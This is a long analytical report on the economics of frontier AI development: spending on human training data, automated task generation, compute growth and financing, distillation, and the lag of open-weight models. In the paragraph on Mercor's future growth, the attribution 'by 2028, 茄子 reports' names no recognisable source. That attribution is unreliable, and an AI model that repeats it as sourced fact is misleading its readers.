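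Together these come to about $5 billion a year, before counting Scale AI and dozens of smaller firms, so a total near $10 billion is plausible. But the individual figures are uncertain. Sacra puts Scale AI's 2024 revenue at $1.5 billion, while Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* cites a Bloomberg figure of about $870 million. Most of the figures in the table are also gross, so they include money the suppliers pass on to their experts. Neither the supplier revenues nor Slator's estimate covers the in-house data teams at OpenAI, xAI and others.

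Zhu and Kang argued in 2025 that human data probably cost more than the compute used to train a frontier model. But laboratories use chips for much more than training the released model, and they spend far more on compute overall than on data. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is about what Slator expects the world to spend on outside data in a year.

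A more direct comparison leaves out the chips that serve customers. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments in the year from September 2025. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $1 billion would be less than a tenth of a year's spending on such compute.

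Human data may be essential to AI companies even though it costs them little. Barber and Denain point out that without good and varied tasks, a company would waste much of the compute it spends on reinforcement learning. Because human data is cheap, companies could pay considerably more for it if they had to.

Foody expects human researchers and human data to stay necessary. His company, Mercor, sells expert work to AI laboratories and raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion in November 2026. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) wrote that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. He has also said that laboratories want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. He has a commercial interest in these claims, although Mercor's revenue has grown quickly.

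Mercor's future growth may not be evidence for Foody's claim about frontier models. The company expects to earn more from start-ups and large ordinary businesses than from model developers by 2028, 茄子 reports. A bank that pays experts to adapt an existing model to its own work adds to Mercor's sales, but this doesn't show that the next frontier model needs those experts. Foody's claim would be hard to defend if the laboratories bought less human work and their models kept improving in fields such as law and medicine.

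### Fewer human hours for each task

AI now helps make training tasks, and this has gone furthest in coding. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that began with about 450,000 proposed code changes from a public archive. Software kept those that fixed a described problem and came with tests. A language model read each project's files and wrote instructions for installing it. The system then ran the tests and kept a task only if at least one test failed before the programmer's fix and every test passed after it. This left 21,336 tasks, or about 5% of the original changes.

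Another project, SWE-smith, uses a language model to add new bugs to working programs, so it doesn't need records of past bugs. Kourabi and Patel think the leading laboratories probably combine the two methods. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, the main public store of code, to train its V3.2 model.

Pipelines like these need very few new human hours per task, but they still depend on code and tests that programmers wrote earlier for their own purposes. ChinaTalk reports that data suppliers now spend heavily on other companies' private code. A laboratory could stop hiring experts to write coding tasks and still run short of good human code to make the tasks from.

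AI can also help make training material outside coding. ChinaTalk notes that an environment loses value as models improve, until a developer might as well ask a model such as GPT-6 Astra to make the example slides, or even the environment itself. The results are uneven. A laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that people often use AI to produce faulty copies of websites that are useless for training. Another researcher worried that contractors paid for their own expertise might be secretly using language models. If many are, some of the data that suppliers sell as human is already partly machine-made. That would not show whether models can keep learning from such data without getting worse.

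Harder tasks may take up the hours that AI saves. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Surge AI, told Fast Company that he sometimes writes a problem he expects no model to solve for two years, then watches the latest ChatGPT solve it in half an hour, Dagens PS reports. Experts then have to write a harder one. Jerry Wu, whose company Halluminate builds environments for financial work, estimates in Inc. Russia that the environments' complexity has to double every six to eight months to stay useful for frontier models. Halluminate's own test has 88 tasks that specialists drew from real company purchases. One requires the model to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and the minutes of four meetings. The best of seven frontier models averaged 51% on the test.

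Mercor's accounts are the closest public evidence on the human share of the work. About two thirds of its revenue goes to its experts. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, rose from 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company forecasts 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If those forecasts hold, people would receive a shrinking share of what customers spend.

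They could still receive more money in total. At June's revenue rate of $2 billion a year and a margin of 33%, Mercor's direct costs were about $1.3 billion a year. The company expects revenue to reach a rate of $2.8 billion a year by the end of 2026. Even if its margin were 46% by then, its direct costs would be about $1.5 billion a year.

However, Mercor's margin could rise without each task taking fewer human hours, because the company could raise its prices, pay its experts less, or sell the same data to several customers. Micro1 earns margins of 80% to 90% on ready-made data that it can sell more than once. It generates some of this data without people, such as automatic descriptions of videos. Mercor also spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026), but the salary figure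 probably excludes its experts' pay because they are contractors.

In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert working as a contractor says a client sharply cut the time allowed for each task while the number of people on the project tripled. Each task took fewer paid hours, but the project may have used more hours overall. She blames the change on pressure to keep every task moving and does not mention help from AI.

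To measure the ratio properly, a laboratory would have to publish how many expert hours went into its training tasks, how much of each task AI drafted, and how much the model learned from each task. Revenue and pay figures aren't enough to work this out. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a model with the same compute, one on new tasks from experts and the other on tasks AI wrote without experts, and then compare them on work neither had practised. If the copy trained on AI-written tasks did as well, and this remained true over several generations of models, laboratories would have little reason to keep buying expert work for training.

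## The view that progress will stay tied to chips and capital

Some economists and AI forecasters take seriously the possibility that a laboratory could stop needing human researchers and new human data but still have to buy more chips every year. Automated researchers would produce ideas faster than the laboratory could test them, so its supply of computing power would limit how fast it progressed.

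### Why more researchers may not be enough

In the spring of 2026, Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, favoured an estimate that AI had made AI researchers about 1.6 times as productive. He calculated that this would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because research needs compute as well as labour. Anthropic's researchers had estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, but the company estimated that even this would less than double the pace of progress. Both calculations depend on how far labour can replace compute, which economists have not yet measured well.

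Some improvements also help mainly in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gundlach and others, who found that pretraining algorithms had improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the scale of frontier models but only about 1.5 a year at small scale. To show where this could lead, Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. With 20 units of compute, capability can reach 400. If capability worked this way, AI researchers could discover much better algorithms but have to wait for more chips to benefit from them.

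The past pattern may be a poor guide, though. Companies expected to have more chips each year, so they had little reason to look for methods that work best in small training runs. University laboratories, which have few chips, do look for them. Cunningham and colleagues think AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might do the same, which could still allow rapid progress.

### Chips that exist and chips still to be bought

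People who stress the importance of compute do not all claim that the stock of chips has to keep growing.

Josh You, a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, which tracks the inputs to AI, calls the scaling of compute "the key physical trend driving frontier AI progress". But in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), he sees no reason to expect progress to stall if growth in compute slows, because even with flat annual spending, companies' stock of chips would grow for years and the chips would improve.

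Dean Ball writes in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that AI's contribution to its own development is "bounded by the capital its builders can marshal". METR was confident that larger training runs did not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, but Ball points out that laboratories have also greatly expanded the inference compute that runs their agents.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) present the strictest version of this view in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that experimental compute alone determines how fast algorithms improve, so extra researchers of any kind make no difference, but they call this assumption contestable. Whitfill also co-wrote the METR note on the economics of self-improvement, which says that the evidence for a bottleneck in compute, experiments or data is not overwhelming and that a long, rapid acceleration remains possible.

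### Where a laboratory's compute goes

The best evidence that experiments matter is how much AI companies spend on them. Josh You estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending in a data analysis for Epoch AI. Press reports, based on documents shown to investors, gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers and $1 billion for research. The research figure was only part of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. He assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the total for research and training $5 billion. Without this adjustment, the total would be $4 billion.

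He then estimated the cost of the final training runs that produced the released models. For GPT-4.5, he assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. On those assumptions, the run would have cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. Even the higher number is less than a quarter of the $5 billion. His central estimate for all the released models together is about $500 million.

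Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, had better data, because they could count the chip-hours that went into Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

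| Developer | Period or project | Research and training compute | Share used by final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo 3 | 8.3 million chip-hours | 17.8% |

MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because one video model accounts for about 40% of its estimated training cost and could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Research jobs tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

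OpenAI used much of the other 90% of its research and training compute for experiments, but some went to synthetic data, basic research and models it never released, though it is often all attributed to experiments. The Olmo 3 figure excludes synthetic data generation, which took another 4.9 million hours on a different kind of chip.

More complicated training seems to need more experiments. For an earlier set of models, whose development was mostly pretraining, Morrison and colleagues found that experiments and failed runs took only about half the compute. Olmo 3 had at least six stages, each of which needed its own experiments. Development took 68.5% of the compute used for pretraining, but more than 91% at every stage of post-training. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) gives a similar breakdown for Moshi, a speech model. Final runs took between 0.9% and 15.5% of the compute,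 depending on the component and the stage. The share was much higher for the language model, the most standard component, than for the newer ones.

A company that spends most of its research compute on experiments presumably believes they are worth the money. Cunningham and colleagues use this reasoning to estimate how much each input matters. If a company spends its budget well, an input's share of the budget equals the percentage by which research output would rise with 1% more of that input. This applies only to small changes from the current mix, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if the number of researchers rose a hundredfold and the number of chips stayed the same.

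### How fast the supply is growing

OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. In You's conversion, this is an increase from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.7 million. The growth rates below come from Epoch AI.

| What is growing | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | About 5 times |
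| OpenAI's total computing power, 2023 to 2025 | About 4 times |
| Anthropic's spending on compute, 2023 to late 2026 | About 4 times |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | About 3 times |
| The world's stock of AI computing power, in 2025 | About 3 times |
| Computing power of new chips added each quarter, since 2024 | About 2.5 times |

The newest of these figures are from the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and that OpenAI had committed about $50 billion for 2026. The growth figure for new chips, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* dates to 29 October, is down from about six times a year in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the evidence for this is not statistically significant.

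The trend in training compute is less certain than it looks, because companies now publish little about their largest runs. The largest run Epoch AI knows of trained xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10^26 operations. New models also don't always need a larger run. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI historically used about 100 times more training compute for each numbered generation of GPT than for the one before, but that GPT-5 broke this pattern.

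OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to outgrow the rest of the industry because they started with a small share of the world's chips. You thinks they had 15% to 20% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. If their computing power grows fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. If the world's grows by only 2.5 times a year, the two companies would need all of it within about three and a half years.

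Before then, their growth would have to slow to roughly the pace of world chip production, or production would have to speed up. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the large cloud companies' planned AI spending for the year at almost $700 billion. You estimated in May that total capital spending on AI would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Once the leading companies had used up their room to expand, sustaining fourfold growth would require this spending to more than double every year. Three doublings would take it to $8 trillion, nearly 8% of current world output. You thinks that would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

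### Paying for chips with future revenue

Revenue from better models pays for more chips, but companies often buy the chips before they earn that revenue. Epoch AI cites a December 2025 report that Anthropic's optimistic projection for that year was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion. The company could keep expanding because investors and lenders expected its revenue to grow.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how this works. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Outside lenders have provided or promised nearly all of that sum. About $34.5 billion is for TPUs, which are chips designed by Google. A company created for the purpose borrows the money in stages, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's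 lease payments go to the lenders, who have a claim on the chips if Anthropic stops paying.

Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part that Broadcom backs, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, which is also repaid last. Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for data centres at five sites, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses on it if the main tenant stops paying rent.

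The lenders' confidence looked justified within months. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue exceeded $47 billion, which allowed it to commit to further purchases. Broadcom and two investment firms plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing systems for frontier laboratories through 2028. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the first thing to stop compute growth.

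Even so, AI still depends on investment. A company that doubles its chips with money its models have earned, or are expected to earn, has still doubled its investment. It needs customers who will pay more each year, and usually lenders who expect them to. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom could lose chip sales and have to pay out on its guarantee just as lenders became more cautious. The largest cloud companies are also running short of their own money. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026.

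A laboratory spends its revenue on chips, and it also needs chips to earn that revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew in early 2026 at a pace that would have multiplied it by 81 in a year. Todd doubted that this could last, partly because there were too few chips to serve so many customers. The price of renting a chip normally falls by about 30% a year, but it had risen by 30% in four months.

Public opposition can also interrupt the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local protests.

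The loop could still help progress accelerate. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, its effect adds to the effect of AI improving its own algorithms, so the two together might produce an acceleration even if each is too weak to do so alone.

### What slower growth in compute would do

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI progress. They measured progress by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model can complete half the time. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency improves at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is the efficiency reached so far and E is experimental compute. A higher β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster, and a higher λ means extra experiments help more.

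Eventually, efficiency in this model grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If that is right and experimental compute quadruples every year, efficiency increases by a factor of about 3.7 a year. If experimental compute stops growing, efficiency still improves, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

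Between 2019 and 2025, compute and the time horizon both grew at steady exponential rates. Whitfill and colleagues derive from this that if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves.

A test of part of the argument used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family had nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. More compute went with a longer time horizon, roughly as the theory predicts, although the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. This supports the link between training compute and time horizon, but it does not test the more disputed assumption that better algorithms depend on experimental compute and not on researchers.

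The forecast is based on OpenAI's own spending projections, reported in September 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A model that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the earlier trend implies. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. If the levelling off in the largest models is real, the delays grow, and the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

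The forecast's dates may already be too late, because it starts from a time horizon that doubles every seven months, whereas Favaro and Clark put the doubling time at about four months in 2026. Under the model, the horizon should grow faster only if compute grows faster too. Laboratories do not publish enough about their research compute to show whether that happened.

Whitfill and colleagues say the forecast holds only until AI systems doing the research can improve software quickly without more chips, which may never happen. In an appendix, they add human researchers to the formula and let them partly replace compute. Under this formula, with OpenAI's staff growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

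The result would change much more if AI agents made the workforce effectively ten times larger every year. By the same formula, this would roughly cancel the effect of halving the growth of compute. That assumes labour can keep replacing compute as easily as before, even when the laboratory has vastly more labour, and it ignores the chips the agents would use.

A direct test would be to watch a leading laboratory's progress after its stock of chips stopped growing. OpenAI and Anthropic are still adding chips too quickly for anyone to observe this.

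## The view that cheap and distilled models make large investment less necessary

A company that waits a few months can build an AI model nearly equivalent to OpenAI's or Anthropic's for much less money, sometimes by training it on their models' outputs. This possibility alarmed investors in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that came close to OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and coding. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day.

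People who think large investment is becoming less necessary point to 80/20 models, which give most of a frontier model's performance for a small part of its cost. If a bank can check its contracts with such a model, it has little reason to pay for a better one. Researchers might also use cheap models to develop the next cheap models, so progress would continue even if nobody paid for another frontier training run.

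Running a capable model has become much cheaper, and so has matching what an older model could do. But progress at the frontier depends on the cost of building a model that can do something for the first time.

### How a student model learns from its teacher

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In ordinary pretraining, a model trained on "The capital of Australia is Canberra" learns only that Canberra came next. If a teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, a student trained on those probabilities also learns that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne.

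To use this information, the developer runs the same text through both models and compares their probabilities at each token. The training program then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, and repeats this over billions of tokens. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give the usual measure of the mismatch, or loss, for one token:

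L = −τ² × Σ p(a) log q(a)

Here p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. A temperature τ above 1 flattens both sets of probabilities, so unlikely tokens count for more. Busbridge and colleagues got their best students with τ at 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Suppose the student gives Canberra 60%, Sydney 30% and Melbourne 10%. With τ at 1, the loss is −(0.9 log 0.6 + 0.08 log 0.3 + 0.02 log 0.1), or about 0.60. Its minimum is about 0.38, reached when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

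A company usually can't see the full probabilities a rival's model assigns to possible tokens, so it trains its own model on the rival's written answers. It sends the rival's model (the teacher) many questions, throws out the bad answers, and trains its own model (the student) to predict the good ones token by token. The loss for each token is −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability the student assigns to y, the token the teacher wrote.

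The written answers carry less information than the teacher's full probabilities. When Busbridge and colleagues trained students on only the teacher's most likely token, the students became overconfident, but students trained on the full probabilities did not. A company can avoid this bias by collecting answers that the teacher samples at random, but it needs many samples to recover the information in one set of probabilities.

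Frontier laboratories also routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for their customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In that case, the same company pays for both the teacher and student models.

### What DeepSeek's training cost left out

DeepSeek made R1 from its earlier model V3 using reinforcement learning, much of it on problems with checkable answers. It then trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions it had generated while making R1.

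DeepSeek found that a small model learned much more from R1's solutions than from practising alone. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%. A model with about a twentieth as many parameters (weights) scored 72.6% after training on R1's solutions, but only 47% after extensive reinforcement learning without them. Even so, DeepSeek concluded in its paper on R1 that going beyond the existing limits of AI might still require more powerful base models and more reinforcement learning.

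The $5.6 million figure that made R1 famous was DeepSeek's estimate of the cost of training V3, calculated by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek later put the extra training for R1 at $294,000. DeepSeek stated in its V3 report that the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the purchase price of DeepSeek's chips.

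The experiments missing from DeepSeek's reported training costs probably cost more than the training itself. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of spending on research and training compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. If V3 and R1 together accounted for a similar share at DeepSeek, the total would have been between $26 million and $48 million. That is still less than 1% of the estimated $5 billion OpenAI spent on such compute in 2024.

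DeepSeek may also have benefited from other companies' spending. OpenAI accused it of distillation after R1 came out, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI have now made the same accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which says that DeepSeek used the outputs of American models to train both V3 and R1. When Nature published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3's web data could have contained AI-generated text.

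A teacher model can require much more compute than its student. Busbridge and colleagues count the compute for training the student, running the teacher on the student's data, and training the teacher. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token, and running it takes about two.

| Part of the work | Size and data | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 0.6 × 10^21 |
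| Running the teacher for the student | 10 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 2 × 10^21 |
| Training the teacher | 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 12 × 10^21 |

In this invented example, a developer that reported only the student's training would report about 4% of the compute. If the teacher were used to train a hundred students, each student's share of the teacher's training compute would be small. Distillation therefore saves the most when somebody has already trained the teacher or has other uses for it.

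### The cost of running a model

In March 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Cheaper chips, smaller models, better software and competition between sellers all contributed.

The price per token of the best models, however, has changed little. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of output for GPT-4 when it launched in 2023. Anthropic's Fable cost $50 in September 2026, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), which cites Fortune. A customer who always wants the best model may pay more per task than before, because current models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, since a company can sell at a loss to win customers.

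Leading companies' small models can nearly match the larger models released months earlier. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, scores 148.7, close to the 150 of the full GPT-5 from seven months earlier but about 7 points behind the full GPT-5.4, released the same month. Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's line of smaller models, scores 156.3, almost level with the 156.6 of Gemini 3.1 Pro from three months earlier.

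The index has no natural zero, so the ratio of these scores doesn't show that GPT-5.4 mini gives 95% of GPT-5.4's performance. How much the gap matters also depends on the task. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete a 100-step task without a mistake 37% of the time. At 98%, it will do so 13% of the time. A small deficit that hardly matters for a short summary could therefore make a model much worse at unattended research.

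However, some of the cheap models of 2026 can handle demanding work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) of the consultancy SemiAnalysis say that GLM 5.3 from Z.ai and Kimi K3 from Moonshot can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. Both are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their weights. Cloutier and colleagues regard open models' ability to do such work as recent, because they think nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

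### The cost of matching an older model

Better algorithms make it cheaper every year to train a model to a given level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues collect three estimates of the yearly gain, from Ho and others (2024), Whitfill and others (2025), and Ho (2026).

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Cost of repeating a $100 million training run two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
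| Ho and others, 2024 | Pretraining | 3 times | $11 million |
| Whitfill and others, 2025 | All of training | 3.5 times | $8 million |
| Ho, 2026 | All of training | 10 times | $1 million |

The last column assumes that compute costs the same throughout, so cheaper chips would lower it further.

The lowest estimate leaves out improvements in post-training, which have been large. The other two both cover the whole process, so this omission can't explain why they differ so much. One likely reason is that training compute since 2024 has to be estimated, and any error in it carries over into the efficiency estimate. The gains also depend on the scale of training.

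Distillation creates another difficulty. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations. It estimates 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, but marks that figure as speculative. Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and GPT-5 scores 150, a difference well within the margin of error. If the estimates are right, Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute, an even faster gain than tenfold a year.

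But Anthropic accuses Moonshot of training on Claude's answers. If it did, Moonshot got some of the benefit of Claude's training without paying for the chips, and the comparison counts that benefit as an improvement in algorithms. Anthropic can use a better algorithm in its next model, but it can't save money by copying a stronger model if none exists.

### How far behind the open models are

The lag between a frontier model and the first open-weight model to match it roughly measures how long others take to catch up. The lag was long at first. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, the open model Llama-3-405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, arrived only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

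The lag of open-weight models has stayed short on general benchmarks. Epoch AI first estimated it at three months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and later at four months for the period since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a similar lag on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer lags for two more specialised abilities.

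| What the test measures | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (ECI), earlier reading | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability (ECI), since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability (Artificial Analysis index), June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

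Public benchmarks may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A four-month gap would then be nearly eight months. Developers can train on material that resembles a public test, even by accident, which is harder to do with a private one. The private scores may be too low, though, because people who run private tests on open models often use outside hosting companies, some of which may run the models badly.

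A model can also be only a few months behind and still be much less capable than the best models. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 60.

The leaders are also further ahead than these lags suggest if they keep stronger models for internal use, as Anthropic has done.

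### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Early attempts at imitation were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But these models had mostly learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style. They made many more factual errors than ChatGPT, and were hardly better than before on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more from improving the underlying model than from imitation.

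Later work showed that this conclusion was too pessimistic about reasoning. Microsoft researchers trained a model called Orca (2023) on millions of answers, many with step-by-step explanations. It matched ChatGPT on a difficult set of reasoning tasks but remained behind GPT-4. The small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions were better still at reasoning. Both projects trained small models on methods as well as answers, and DeepSeek also started from much better base models than those of 2023. A small model can learn to check its work from a few hundred thousand examples, but it can't learn all the facts stored in a large model from so few.

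None of these students surpassed its best teacher overall. Busbridge and colleagues studied when a student can surpass its teacher in pretraining, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. A student sometimes predicted real text better than its teacher, but only when it was larger than the teacher and learned from a limited amount of the teacher's output. With much more of that output, it copied the teacher more closely and lost the advantage.

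Busbridge and colleagues found that a small student model gains from a stronger teacher only up to a point. Beyond that, the teacher's probabilities become too hard for the student to imitate, and the student gets worse. They call this the capacity gap. To benefit from an excellent teacher, a developer may therefore need a larger student, which costs more to train and run.

Given enough data and compute, ordinary training always did at least as well as distillation. Distillation was more efficient only when the teacher already existed or had other uses and the budget for the student was below a threshold that rose with the student's size. A developer that wanted a single model and had no teacher did better to train it directly.

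These results fit the idea that distillation spreads the benefits of an expensive model without replacing it. But Busbridge and colleagues measured how well models predicted ordinary web text, and most of their models scored close to chance on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Their results may not apply to a frontier model that learns to reason from another model's solutions.

Such a student can surpass its teacher. If the teacher solves a hard problem in one attempt out of ten, a developer can use a verifier to find the correct solution and train the student only on that. The student may then solve similar problems more reliably than the teacher. A student can also learn from several teachers. The American agencies say that Chinese companies try to copy the best abilities of each leading American model, so a student might combine one teacher's coding ability with another's mathematical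 ability. It could then be better overall than either teacher, even if it never beat the stronger one in any single field.

A developer can also train the student further with reinforcement learning, which scores the student on the task and not against the teacher. OpenAI told the US Congress in February 2026 that Chinese developers had moved from copying chains of reasoning to combining synthetic data with further training of this general kind, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. A developer that trains this way is doing its own research and needs the chips for it.

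### What the leaders say their rivals are taking

American developers complained repeatedly about distillation in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic was naming seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba and Xiaomi. In the largest case, according to Exame, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba, and said that they used Claude's answers to help train Alibaba's Qwen models.

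This many answers would cost little compared with developing a frontier model. If each answer contained 1,000 tokens and Alibaba had paid $50 per million tokens, the total would have been about $7.6 million. At 10,000 tokens each, it would have been about $76 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

The number of exchanges doesn't tell us how much Qwen improved, though. Some of the exchanges may have been useless for training, and Alibaba used its own researchers and chips for much of the remaining work. The American agencies make a stronger claim, that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". If they are right, these companies would slow down considerably without American models to learn from.

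Anthropic has commercial reasons to stress the role of copying, and it has long supported restrictions on China's access to chips. Tian Feng, a former research head at the AI company SenseTime, replies in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times that distillation is a standard technique across the industry and that Anthropic is trying to protect a monopoly (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The technique's wide use makes it harder to treat as peculiar to China, but doesn't show that the Chinese companies had permission.

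American companies also use Chinese models to train their own. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used models including Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. If Moonshot, Kimi's developer, had trained Kimi K2.5 on Claude's outputs, some of Anthropic's spending would have indirectly helped to train Inkling.

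### What would happen if the leader stopped

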